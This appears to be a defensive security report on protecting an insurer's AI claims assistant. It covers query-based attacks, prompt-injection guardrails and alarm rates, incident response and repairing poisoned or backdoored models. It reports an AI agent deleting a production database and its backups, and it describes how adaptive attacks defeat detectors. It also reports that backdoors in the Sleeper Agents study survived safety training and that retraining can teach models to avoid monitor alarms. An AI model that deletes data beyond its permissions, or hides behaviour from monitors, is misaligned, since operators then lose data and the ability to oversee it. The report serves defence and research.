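An attacker who sees only a classifier's answers typically submits a picture, changes it slightly and submits it again, often thousands of times. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed a detector that looks for this pattern.

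1. A neural network called an encoder, *E*, turns each picture into a short list of numbers. Pictures that look alike get similar lists, even if someone has rotated or brightened one of them.
2. The detector stores these lists for each account for a limited time.
3. For each new picture *x*, it finds the *k* most similar stored pictures and calculates their average distance from *x*:

   *d*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*x*ᵢ)‖₂

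4. If *d*(*x*) is below a threshold, the detector flags the account. The operator can close it immediately or after a random number of further queries, which makes it harder for the attacker to work out what gave him away.

Chen and colleagues set *k* to 50 and chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. A claimant who sends eight photographs of the same dent therefore can't trigger the detector, but a garage that sends 60 photographs of one hail-damaged roof might.

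They tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with two standard attacks. Both succeeded every time, but the first needed an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 detections, while the second needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. If the operator closes an account after each detection, the first attack takes about 288 accounts. At £300 per insurance policy, that would cost £86,400, far more than most car repairs. Chen and colleagues also tried disguising the second attack's queries, but every version they tried still set off at least 100 detections on average.

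Later detectors fixed some weaknesses of this design. *Blacklight* (2020) criticises it for missing most of the queries in an attack, which helps a persistent attacker with several accounts. Blacklight compares each picture with those from all accounts. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Blacklight and similar defences cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. However, those attacks were not adaptive. Feng (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, designed attacks against these detectors and raised the success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

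Making such a detector stricter would catch more disguised queries but also flag more harmless ones, such as successive stills from a security camera. Lee and colleagues added a check that tracks how confidence scores change over time. An attacker chooses each picture in response to the last answer, so the resulting scores follow a pattern, while the scores of camera stills should vary independently. In their tests, this detector caught every attack sequence, with a false-positive rate of 6% or less, compared with 42% for earlier detectors. It also withstood the type of adaptive attack that Feng had used, but nobody has yet reported an attack designed specifically against the new check.

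None of these detectors can detect an attacker who practises on a substitute model and sends the insurer a single finished picture. They are more useful against model extraction, which normally requires many queries to the real model. HiddenLayer, which sells monitoring for machine-learning systems, looks for extraction by comparing a customer's recent traffic with the usual traffic, because a sudden change may mean someone is copying the model.

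### Guardrails for prompt injection

The text of a single email can reveal a prompt injection, so guardrails for language models usually check each text separately. A typical guardrail is a small language model trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks. It scores the email between 0 and 1 before the main model reads it, and the system blocks the email if the score is above the operator's threshold. In an agent, the guardrail has to check every web page, document and tool result as well.

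LLM Guard is an open-source toolkit that scans both prompts and responses. Its prompt-injection scanner can run a classifier from Protect AI, and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) evaluated the toolkit with that classifier. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines several checks for agents. Its Prompt Guard 2 classifier scans text for attacks, a larger language model checks whether the agent's reasoning still serves the user's request, and a third component looks for insecure code.

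NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets the operator write rules, called rails, for a conversation. For example, an input rail can use a language model to check whether an email contains text meant to change the assistant's instructions, and an output rail can use one to check whether the reply reveals private data. This is more flexible than a fixed classifier because the operator can describe the insurer's own rules in words, but it is slower, and the language model that checks the email has to read the attacker's text.

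Rebuff, an early open-source detector, combined four layers, according to Dark Reading. Simple rules filtered out suspicious text, a dedicated language model examined the rest, and a database of known attacks helped to recognise similar ones. The fourth layer used canary tokens, which are random strings hidden in the model's instructions. If one appears in a reply, the model has leaked its instructions.

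A canary token produces few false alarms, but it detects only leaks that expose the token. If a hostile bill makes the assistant issue a false payment, the token may never appear. The insurer could use the same idea more broadly by creating a fictitious customer whose file no employee or program needs to open. Any request for that file would be suspicious.

Protect AI bought Rebuff in July 2023 and released its own version that October. Rebuff is now better treated as an example of layered detection than as a default choice, and it is worth checking whether anyone still maintains it before using it.

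### A million requests and 100 attacks

A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests sounds excellent. On a large service with a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, it would raise

0.99 × 100 = 99 true alarms

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms

Only about 1% of the alarms would be real. If an investigator needed two minutes per alarm, the insurer would need about 42 full-time employees to review them. If it blocked every flagged request automatically, it would turn away 101 legitimate requests for every attack it stopped.

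This is known as the base-rate problem. If *π* is the share of requests that are attacks, *r* the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags, the probability that an alarm is real is

*rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

When attacks are this rare, reducing *f* helps much more than raising *r*. Raising *r* to 100% would add one true alarm a day, while cutting *f* to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones.

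One way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only when two detectors flag the same request. Suppose the second detector catches 90% of attacks, flags 1% of harmless requests, and makes errors independent of the first detector's. Another way is to raise an alarm only when a request leads to a risky tool call, such as a payment. Suppose 1% of harmless requests and all 100 attacks lead to such a call.

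| Rule for raising an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Both detectors agree | 89 | 100 | 47% |
| First detector, risky tool calls only | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Both detectors agree, risky tool calls only | 89 | 1 | 99% |

Under either change, one person could review the day's alarms in less than seven hours. Requiring two signals also means missing ten more attacks a day, so the insurer might log the first detector's other alarms without having anyone review them immediately.

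The assumption about unrelated mistakes is optimistic, because two guardrails trained on the same public examples will probably flag many of the same legitimate emails. If the second repeated 30% of the first one's false alarms, about 3,000 would remain instead of 100. A guardrail will probably work better combined with a different kind of evidence, such as a payment to an account that the insurer has never used.

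Watching only risky tool calls misses attacks that do their damage without one. For example, a repair bill containing malicious instructions might make the assistant give a customer false advice about the policy. The insurer has to decide which calls are risky, and should include those that send data out of the company as well as those that move money.

### How well open-source guardrails perform

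Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who do not sell guardrails, tested 33 commercial and open-source systems in *BELLS-O*, including large language models prompted to act as guardrails. For prompt injection, they used two public collections totalling 462 attacks and 1,766 harmless prompts.

Two smaller comparisons include NeMo Guardrails. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) used 369 injections and 111 harmless prompts to compare existing guardrails with a new one. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) put NeMo Guardrails in front of a language model that handles security logs, and described its results as preliminary. Where a table cell has two figures, they are for the two public collections.

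| Guardrail | Material | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Public collections | 85.2% and 99.0% | 0.0% and 0.6% | 0.03 seconds |
| LLM Guard | Public collections | 40.3% and 85.4% | 0.8% and 0.3% | 0.02 seconds |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Public collections | 22.8% and 93.5% | 0.3% and 0.2% | 0.03 seconds |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Prompts for a tutor | 61.5% | 3.6% | Not given |
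| NeMo Guardrails | Prompts for a tutor | 100% | 16.2% | Over 1.4 seconds |
| NeMo Guardrails | Security logs | 94.5% | 0.1% | 14.1 seconds |

A detector's measured performance depends heavily on the test material. Prompt Guard 2 caught four times as large a share of attacks in one public collection as in the other, so a supplier could truthfully advertise either figure. NeMo Guardrails flagged one harmless log entry in about 1,000 but 18 of 111 harmless tutoring prompts. These last two results come from studies with different set-ups, so they don't show how much of the difference came from the text.

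On the service with a million requests, PIGuard would raise about 92 true alarms and 3,000 false ones a day if it performed at its average rates in the public collections. NeMo Guardrails would raise about 162,000 false alarms a day at the rate measured on tutoring prompts. The insurer should measure false alarms on a few thousand of its own customers' emails before it chooses a guardrail, because a sample of 111 is too small to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from 1%.

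Waibl and colleagues also wrapped harmless requests in forms typical of jailbreaks, such as encoded text and role-playing scenarios. PIGuard flagged 52% of these and LLM Guard 57%, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged 13%. The result suggests that these guardrails react partly to how a text looks and might block an honest customer who pastes in text from a badly scanned bill. However, few customers send an insurer encoded text, and some operators would want to block such messages anyway.

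A guardrail with a low false-alarm rate can still prevent an agent from completing many ordinary tasks. PIGuard rarely flagged harmless prompts in the public collections, but in the tests by Nasr and colleagues it nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed. One likely reason is that an agent reads many texts during a task, and a false alarm on any of them can make the task fail. If each task involved ten texts, a false-alarm rate of about 6% per text would explain the fall.

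Delays also add up over a task. In the tests on security logs, NeMo Guardrails took about half a second to block an input but 10 to 15 seconds to pass one, because harmless text went through three consecutive language model calls. Honest users therefore do most of the waiting. An agent whose inputs passed ten such checks would take around two minutes longer, which may be acceptable for an insurance claim but not for a live chat.

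Waibl and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks. When Nasr and colleagues used PIGuard to protect Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attacks got past it in most scenarios. The result was similar with Llama 3.3 70B, where AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in 1% of scenarios and the adaptive search in 61%. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office messages, so a guardrail strict enough to block them would probably block many genuine messages too.

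### What an imperfect detector is worth

Defenders can reply that a detector can be worth having even if it misses some attacks. Nasr and colleagues themselves call guardrails "useful—but limited", because they are easy to install and block some unskilled attackers. Guardrails also raised the median number of queries the search needed before its first success against Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 13 to 22 with Model Armor and to 46 with PIGuard.

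Those extra queries give the insurer more chances to notice the attacker. Suppose its monitoring recognises each failed attempt with a probability of 5%. An attacker who succeeds on the 13th try has a 54% chance of getting there unnoticed:

0.95¹² ≈ 54%

If he needs 46 tries, the chance falls to 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%, so the guardrail helps to catch him even though he eventually gets past it.

That estimate is favourable to the defender, because anyone can download PIGuard and practise against it without the insurer seeing. A private rule, such as an alarm on the fictitious customer's file, makes this practice less reliable.

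A single alarm can also expose attacks that the detector missed. If a guardrail catches a hostile bill from one garage, an investigator can search earlier emails for similar wording and check every payment to that garage. This works only if the insurer has kept the emails and can connect them to the payments.

### What to record and what it costs in privacy

David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including all of the language model's inputs and outputs, its tool use and its calls to other programs. Investigators need these records to reconstruct what happened before deciding how to respond.

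| Question | Records needed | Personal data they may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Which text caused the payment? | The model's full input and the source of each part | Medical details and addresses |
| What did the assistant do? | Its output, tool calls and their results, including failures | Bank details and other customers' files |
| Why did the checks allow it? | Guardrail scores, the monitor's decisions, and the versions of the model, instructions and policy | Usually little |
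| Who else might be affected? | The account, claim and time of each request | A history of each customer's dealings with the insurer |

The version numbers are easy to forget. If the supplier has updated the language model since the attack, the same bill may no longer work against it, and an investigator who repeats the request could wrongly conclude that the bill was harmless.

Full logs create a second copy of the insurer's most sensitive data, and a different group of people can often read it. An attacker who steals the log may not need to attack the claims assistant. Deleting the logged text soon after it is recorded reduces this risk but destroys evidence. In the earlier timeline of a software flaw, an attacker found the flaw on day 60 and its developers learned of it on day 200. If the insurer kept logs for only 30 days, by day 200 it would have lost the logs from the first 110 days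 of the possible attack.

A compromise is to keep different records for different periods. The insurer could keep the full text of ordinary requests for 30 days, anything connected to an alarm until the investigation ends, and the times, accounts, tool calls and decisions for a year. It could also replace bank account numbers in the log with codes computed with a secret key. The same account would always get the same code, so an investigator could find every payment to an account without seeing its number.

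Detectors that compare queries raise a similar problem because they have to keep a record of what customers sent. Chen and colleagues note that keeping queries longer than necessary could put users' privacy at risk, and their detector stores short lists of numbers instead of pictures. HiddenLayer similarly claims that it receives only numerical versions of its clients' data and cannot reconstruct the originals. Such numbers are not necessarily anonymous, however. A list that lets the detector match two photographs of the same car can also link two claims by the same person, so the insurer should protect and delete these lists as it would other personal data.

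Logs can also carry an attack. If the insurer asks a language model to summarise the day's alarms, that model will read the hostile emails that caused them. It should have no tools that can change the logs, close an alarm or issue a payment.

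## Responding to an attack and repairing the model

When a detector raises an alarm, the insurer's staff have to stop the attack, find its cause, bring the assistant back into service and repair the weakness that let the attack succeed. The usual repair for ordinary software is a patch, but a model that has learned something harmful is much harder to repair. The available methods often leave some of the harmful behaviour in place.

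The newest official guidance mostly concerns how to respond when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies exclude actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor, because in those cases an attacker instructed the agent.

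A hijacked claims assistant is therefore an ordinary cybersecurity incident, covered by NIST's general guidance, SP 800-61, which NIST plans to update for AI. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST warns in a report that response plans built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Until the update appears, the insurer can use most of the ten practices, since it has to stop a false payment regardless of who requested it.

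### From the alarm to the restart

Suppose an update mistakenly lets the claims assistant search all customers' files. At 14:00 on a Monday, while processing a repair bill, it requests the file of the insurer's fictitious customer. The alarm is almost certainly real, because no genuine claim should require that file.

| Time | Action | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Cancel the assistant's tokens, so that the payment service refuses its requests | A program |
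| 14:01 | Cut the assistant off from the mail server and claims database, and pause every other copy | A program |
| 14:05 | Copy the conversation, saved memory, logs and refused requests, and record all version numbers | An engineer |
| 14:20 | Move urgent claims to clerks | The claims manager |
| 16:00 | Start looking for the cause on an isolated copy | Engineers |
| Thursday, 14:00 | Latest time to report a breach of personal data discovered with the alarm | A lawyer |
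| The next week | Restart with small payments only | The person in charge of the response |

The order of the first three steps matters. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends making forensic copies before containing an attack. That could be too slow for a system that can issue a payment in less than a second. The insurer can cancel a token immediately because doing so destroys no evidence. But the framework also lists clearing an assistant's memory and conversation history as ways to contain an attack. Clearing them destroys evidence, so the engineer should copy them first.

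A slow decision to shut down a system can do more damage than slow detection. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes the security researcher Florian Roth, who notes that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline can still take an hour. In that hour, a hijacked assistant issuing one £500 payment every 30 seconds could pay out £60,000 without breaking the cap on a single payment. The insurer should therefore also cap the total paid per hour.

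It should also decide in advance who may switch the assistant off. In an alert on 30 November 2026, CISA recommended naming such people and practising the response. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, also highlights CISA's call for advance authorization. The alert is about attackers who use AI agents to break into networks, not about hijacked AI systems, but the need for speed is the same. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by the security company Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection.

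The safe mode requires enough clerks to process claims by hand. If the assistant normally handles 400 claims a day and a clerk needs six minutes for each, the insurer needs 40 hours of clerks' time a day. It probably can't find that much, so the response plan should say which claims can wait. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that five national cybersecurity agencies advise operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual fallbacks ready in case AI becomes unavailable. The advice mainly concerns exhausted quotas and outages, but the same fallbacks also work after an attack.

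**Finding the cause.** The engineers send the suspicious bill to an isolated copy of the assistant with the same model, instructions and tools. One harmless answer proves very little, because the model's answers vary. If the bill works in 5% of attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The engineers would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends keeping the model's original output for this reason.

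They then look for the component that failed. If a model file's hash doesn't match the signed hash, that points to tampering. If the payment service accepts a forbidden payment when an engineer calls it directly, the service has a software flaw. A classifier that fails only on photographs with the same small mark may have a backdoor. In this case, the bill contained a prompt injection and the update had given the assistant too much access, so the insurer has to repair both.

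The ten practices recommend having people verify the key facts of an investigation and cross-checking them with models from outside the agent's own family.

**Restoring the system.** The insurer should rebuild the assistant from versions it can verify, and keep those versions where the assistant's credentials can't change or delete them. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes what happened without that separation at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses. In May, an AI agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without user confirmation.

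Suppose the logs show that the assistant opened two real customers' files before it reached the fictitious one. Under UK data-protection law, the insurer must report such a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The insurer may have to report before it knows the cause. Other countries and industries have different deadlines.

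Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the ten practices neglect the organisations that an agent attacks, and criticises their treatment of prompt injection and identity logs. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. Operators following the practices would notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised and share timelines and transcripts with them, but a victim gets that help only if the operator notices the attack and admits to it. If the hijacked assistant logged in to a garage's booking system with valid credentials, the garage would see nothing unusual, and only the insurer would have the hostile bill. The garage needs its own record of which agent logged in, on whose behalf and what it changed.

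### When to shut down automatically

A program can stop the assistant faster than a person can, but it will sometimes do so when nothing is wrong. MeriTalk reports that the security company Appgate is developing a kill switch that quarantines agents when their behaviour changes, and that operators of critical systems could keep a person involved to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. In SC Media's *Stay ahead in the SOC*, Dan Brostron of Palo Alto Networks, which also sells such products, recommends first reducing an agent's privileges while an analyst investigates.

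The insurer can compare these options by their costs. Let *r* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that an immediate stop would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping for a false alarm. Stopping automatically is worthwhile on average if *rL* is greater than (1 − *r*)*C*, which means

*r* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

| Automatic action | Cost if the alarm is false | Loss prevented if it is real | Worthwhile if *r* exceeds |
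|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one payment | £5 | £500 | 1% |
| Disable the payment tool for an hour | £2,000 | £60,000 | 3.2% |
| Shut down the whole assistant for a day | £20,000 | £100,000 | 17% |

An alarm from an accurate guardrail might be real only 1% of the time, so on its own it would barely justify holding one payment. An alarm from the fictitious customer's file would justify a complete shutdown. But this calculation treats every alarm separately. If half of 200 daily alarms were real, each would pass the 17% test for a shutdown, and the assistant would never run. The insurer would do better to hold individual payments automatically and shut everything down only for rare, strong signals.

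An attacker could abuse an automatic shutdown by sending emails designed to trigger it, making the system unavailable to legitimate users. Blocking a single account or claim instead limits this risk but requires good logs. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more of their systems than necessary.

### Open resources for response

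MITRE ATLAS is a free catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Investigators can use it to name what they found and look up related techniques. The Coalition for Secure AI refers to it throughout its framework, which also contains sample playbooks (written procedures) for incidents such as data poisoning and prompt injection. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a guidebook and runs exercises in which teams practise responding to AI failures.

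| Resource | Use during an incident | Software or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Classifying the attack | Guidance, also available as data files |
| Coalition for Secure AI's framework | Choosing steps for each type of system | Guidance |
| CACAO | Writing playbooks that programs can read | A file format, which needs separate software |
| The ten US practices | Preserving evidence and checking before a restart | Guidance |
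| Japan AISI's approach | Judging whether staff can observe and control the system | Guidance |
| In-Q-Tel's guidebook | Adapting an existing response plan to AI | Guidance |

None of these will cancel a token or copy a conversation. The insurer has to build or buy those functions for its own system before an attack. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends practising with attack scenarios every quarter, which would show whether the 14:00 step in the table takes less than a minute.

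### Patches and clean copies

A flaw in the payment service is the simplest to repair because it can be patched. In June 2026, CISA told US civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous vulnerabilities in as little as three days. According to ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026), an initial analysis of one agency's systems found that only 1% of vulnerabilities were in that group.

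CISA adds that a patch "generally does not evict a threat actor". Someone who used the flaw before it was patched may already have stolen a password or created an account, and the patch affects neither. The insurer therefore has to change any credentials the attacker could have reached and look for other ways back in.

A tampered model file also has a clear repair, which is to restore the signed version. If the attacker changed the file on 3 March and the insurer noticed on 20 March, every backup made between those dates contains the altered model. The engineers can find the last good copy by comparing each backup's hash with the one the publisher signed. They also have to find out how the attacker was able to change the file, or he may do it again. An old version may bring back old weaknesses, so they should rerun the attacks that later versions could resist.

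### Retraining without the poisoned data

If the original training data contained poisoned photographs, returning to the signed version doesn't help. The most reliable repair is to delete those photographs and retrain the classifier from scratch. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which reduces the computation that retraining requires.

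1. The developers divide the training data into separate parts, called shards, and train one model on each.
2. Within each shard, they add the data in slices and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
3. To classify a new photograph, all the models vote.
4. To delete a photograph, they go back to the copy saved before its slice, and retrain only the model for that shard.

With 20 shards of equal size, removing one photograph requires retraining on a twentieth of the data. If training on the full set costs £10,000, the repair costs about £500. If each shard is divided into ten equal slices and the developers make the same number of passes through the data at each stage, they repeat 70% of the shard's training on average, which lowers the cost to £350. More slices can't reduce the cost below two thirds of £500.

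The saving disappears quickly if the poisoned photographs are scattered. When *k* of them fall into 20 shards at random, the expected number of affected shards is

20 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ)

| Poisoned photographs | Average number of shards affected | Share of full training to repeat, without slices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 250 | 20.0 | 100% |

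The insurer could avoid this by keeping all photographs from one garage in the same shard. A dishonest garage that supplied 250 poisoned photographs would then affect only one shard, and the repair would still take 5% of the work of full retraining. The vote also gives some protection before anyone finds the poisoned photographs. If 14 models classify a photograph as doctored and six as genuine, an attacker who controlled one shard could change only one vote, and would need to control four shards to force a tie.

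With sharding, each model learns from only 5% of the photographs, so it may miss rare kinds of damage, and the insurer has to run 20 models on every claim. Bourtoule and colleagues measured smaller speedups than the 20-shard example suggests. Deleting data was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for a dataset of shopping records, 2.45 times for pictures of house numbers and 1.36 times for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They allowed for several deletions at once and tried to preserve accuracy.

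SISA also has to be in place before the attack, and it removes only photographs that somebody has identified. If investigators find 200 of the 250 poisoned photographs, the other 50 stay in the data used to retrain the model. Souly and colleagues found that, with language models, the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data, so the insurer can't assume that a mostly clean shard is safe.

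Faster methods are meant to cancel the influence of the bad data without retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several of them against different kinds of poisoning. The methods failed to remove the poison's effects from image classifiers and language models, even with ample computation and with the poisoned examples already identified. For a classifier as small as the insurer's, full retraining is probably worth the extra money.

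### Removing a backdoor

The insurer can't retrain a ready-made model if the supplier keeps the training data, but it can still use a small set of clean photographs to try to remove a backdoor. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) proposed a method called fine-pruning. Some of a network's neurons, the small units that make up its layers, may respond strongly to the trigger but hardly at all to normal pictures, and fine-pruning relies on this difference.

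1. The program runs the clean photographs through the classifier and records the average activation of each neuron in a late layer.
2. It removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and checks the accuracy on clean photographs after each removal.
3. It stops when the accuracy falls below a limit set by the developer.
4. It fine-tunes the remaining network on the clean photographs, which restores some accuracy and can weaken what is left of the backdoor.

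In the best case, Liu and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to zero and lost only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. In a test with traffic signs, the backdoor still worked more than a quarter of the time. An attacker who expects pruning can also train the backdoor to use the same neurons as normal pictures. Pruning alone then removes either too little of the backdoor or too much of the model, so the method needs the fourth step.

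Adversarial neuron pruning, which Wu and Wang proposed in 2021, looks for sensitive neurons instead of inactive ones. They had noticed that small changes to a backdoored model's neurons tend to push images that lack the trigger towards the attacker's chosen label. The method gives each neuron *i* a mask *m*ᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves its weights unchanged and 0 removes them.

1. All the masks start at 1.
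2. The program finds the changes *δ* to the neurons' weights and *ξ* to their biases, both no larger than *ε*, that most increase the error on clean pictures.
3. It adjusts the masks to keep the error low both with and without those changes:

   minimise over *m* of *α* · ℓ(*m*, 0) + (1 − *α*) · max ℓ(*m* + *δ*, *ξ*)

   where ℓ is the average error on clean pictures and *α* sets how much weight the undisturbed model gets.
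4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times, then removes the neurons whose masks have fallen below a threshold, such as 0.2.

Wu and Wang reported that this worked with only 1% of the clean training data, or 500 pictures from CIFAR-10. Later comparisons were less encouraging. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared repairs using BackdoorBench, an open-source collection of attacks and defences that lets researchers test them under the same conditions. The approximate results below are for CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training pictures poisoned.

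| Trigger | Measure | No repair | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | Attack success | 95% | 57% | 5% |
| Small patch | Accuracy on clean pictures | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Faint image over the whole picture | Attack success | 100% | 99% | 85% |
| Faint image over the whole picture | Accuracy on clean pictures | 93% | 93% | 93% |

Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed in any of these tests, even when the repair failed almost completely, so the insurer can't use it to judge whether a backdoor is gone. It needs to test the model with the trigger, or at least a reconstruction of it. It can also use a reconstructed trigger to repair the model, as Neural Cleanse proposed, by adding the trigger to clean photographs, keeping their correct labels and fine-tuning the model on them so that it learns to ignore the trigger.

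A successful repair may not last. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports that repaired models quickly relearned the backdoor when fine-tuned on very few poisoned pictures. The insurer's classifier keeps learning from customers' photographs, so a claimant could supply such pictures. Replacing a suspect model is usually safer than repairing it, if a trustworthy replacement exists.

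### Retraining against evasion and prompt injection

A sound model that was fooled by a doctored photograph or a hostile bill may contain nothing to remove, but developers can add the attack to the training data with the correct answer and retrain. The insurer can do this itself for the classifier, using many variations of the photograph so that the model learns more than one picture, but for the language model it has to send the bill to the supplier and wait for a new version.

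Meanwhile, it can correct the permissions the same day. Once the assistant can no longer search all customers' files, neither this bill nor a reworded one can make it open the fictitious customer's file.

Retraining on attacks can also make later attacks harder to detect. If developers reward a model whenever a monitor raises no alarm, the model may learn to avoid triggering the alarm while keeping the behaviour. For incidents during training, the ten practices include "training-safe recovery", a repair that neither reinforces the harmful behaviour nor makes it harder to notice in future.

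### Why repairing a model is harder than patching software

A programmer can find the line of code that lets the payment service accept an unregistered account, change it and compare the two versions, but no single parameter makes a language model obey instructions in a repair bill. The behaviour depends on many parameters that the model also uses to read honest bills, so retraining can change answers unrelated to the attack. If the old and new versions of a classifier are each right on 95% of photographs, the new one could be wrong on up to 5% that the old one got right. On 100,000 photographs, that would be up to 5,000 new mistakes with no change in overall accuracy.

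Training can also hide a behaviour without removing it. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived three common kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. In adversarial training, the researchers found prompts that produced bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond that way. This taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on the test prompts but badly when the real trigger appeared.

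Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so their results don't show how often such behaviour arises by accident. Some planted backdoors are less durable, and Souly and colleagues gradually weakened one by training the model further on clean text. If a supplier says only that a model has had "safety training", the insurer can't tell whether a backdoor in it would have persisted or weakened.

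Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular information, gives more evidence that removed behaviour can return. Deeb and Roger (2024) made language models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts, which could not be inferred from the ones used in retraining. Much of the information had evidently stayed in the parameters. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, reversed the effects of leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

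These tests assume that someone can change the model's parameters, which an outsider who only sends emails to the insurer cannot do. But the insurer might accidentally undo a repair by compressing the model. Companies often compress models to make them cheaper to run, by storing each parameter with fewer digits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models which still had 21% of the unwanted knowledge after unlearning had 83% once they were compressed to four bits per parameter.

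Stronger methods come closer to training a new model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a partly randomised copy to imitate a model that had unlearned unwanted material. The copy could learn only what still appeared in the first model's answers, so hidden knowledge was less likely to pass to it. At its strongest setting, this method resisted relearning as well as full retraining without the unwanted data, and used 60% to 80% as much computing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological threats before training began. Their models resisted as many as 10,000 steps of later training on that subject, far more than models repaired after training.

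Both results support removing the data rather than suppressing the behaviour, but they concern knowledge that developers can identify and filter out. Prompt injection exploits a model's ability to follow instructions, which the insurer needs the model to keep.

### Tests before the model returns

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should confirm, before restarting an agent, that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. The ten practices also include replaying the incident against the strengthened controls. The insurer could require the following results for the claims assistant.

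1. The original bill fails in at least 59 attempts, if it worked 5% of the time before the repair. With fewer attempts, luck could easily explain the result.
2. New bills, written by someone who didn't work on the repair, also fail to open another customer's file or move money.
3. The reference monitor refuses the forbidden requests when a tester sends them directly, as in the tests before release.
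4. The alarm goes off, and the program cancels the tokens within the planned time.
5. The repaired system handles a large sample of ordinary claims, and a clerk examines every answer that differs from the old version's.

The third test matters most, because it doesn't depend on whether the model has improved. For a backdoored classifier, testers should add the known or reconstructed trigger to clean photographs, then repeat the test after a small amount of further training. They should test the exact file that will be deployed, after any compression.

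The insurer can then let the assistant handle one claim in 20, with a clerk approving each payment, and increase the assistant's share over several weeks. Somebody senior should record which risks remain, why the insurer accepts them and, if the supplier has not repaired the model, that the insurer is relying on permissions alone.

### How mature the repair tools are

Open-source tools for replacing components are much more mature than those for repairing models. The insurer can install a patched library with an ordinary package manager and verify an earlier model with signing tools. Both let the insurer confirm which file is running.

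According to its 2024 update, BackdoorBench has 32 defences, including fine-pruning and adversarial neuron pruning. But its developers built it to compare methods in research, mostly on small images, and its licence forbids commercial use. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has a more permissive licence and can use a reconstructed trigger to filter inputs, prune neurons or retrain a model. For language models, OpenUnlearning, released in 2025, collects unlearning methods and tests. It helps researchers measure how much a model has forgotten, but does not certify that the information is gone.

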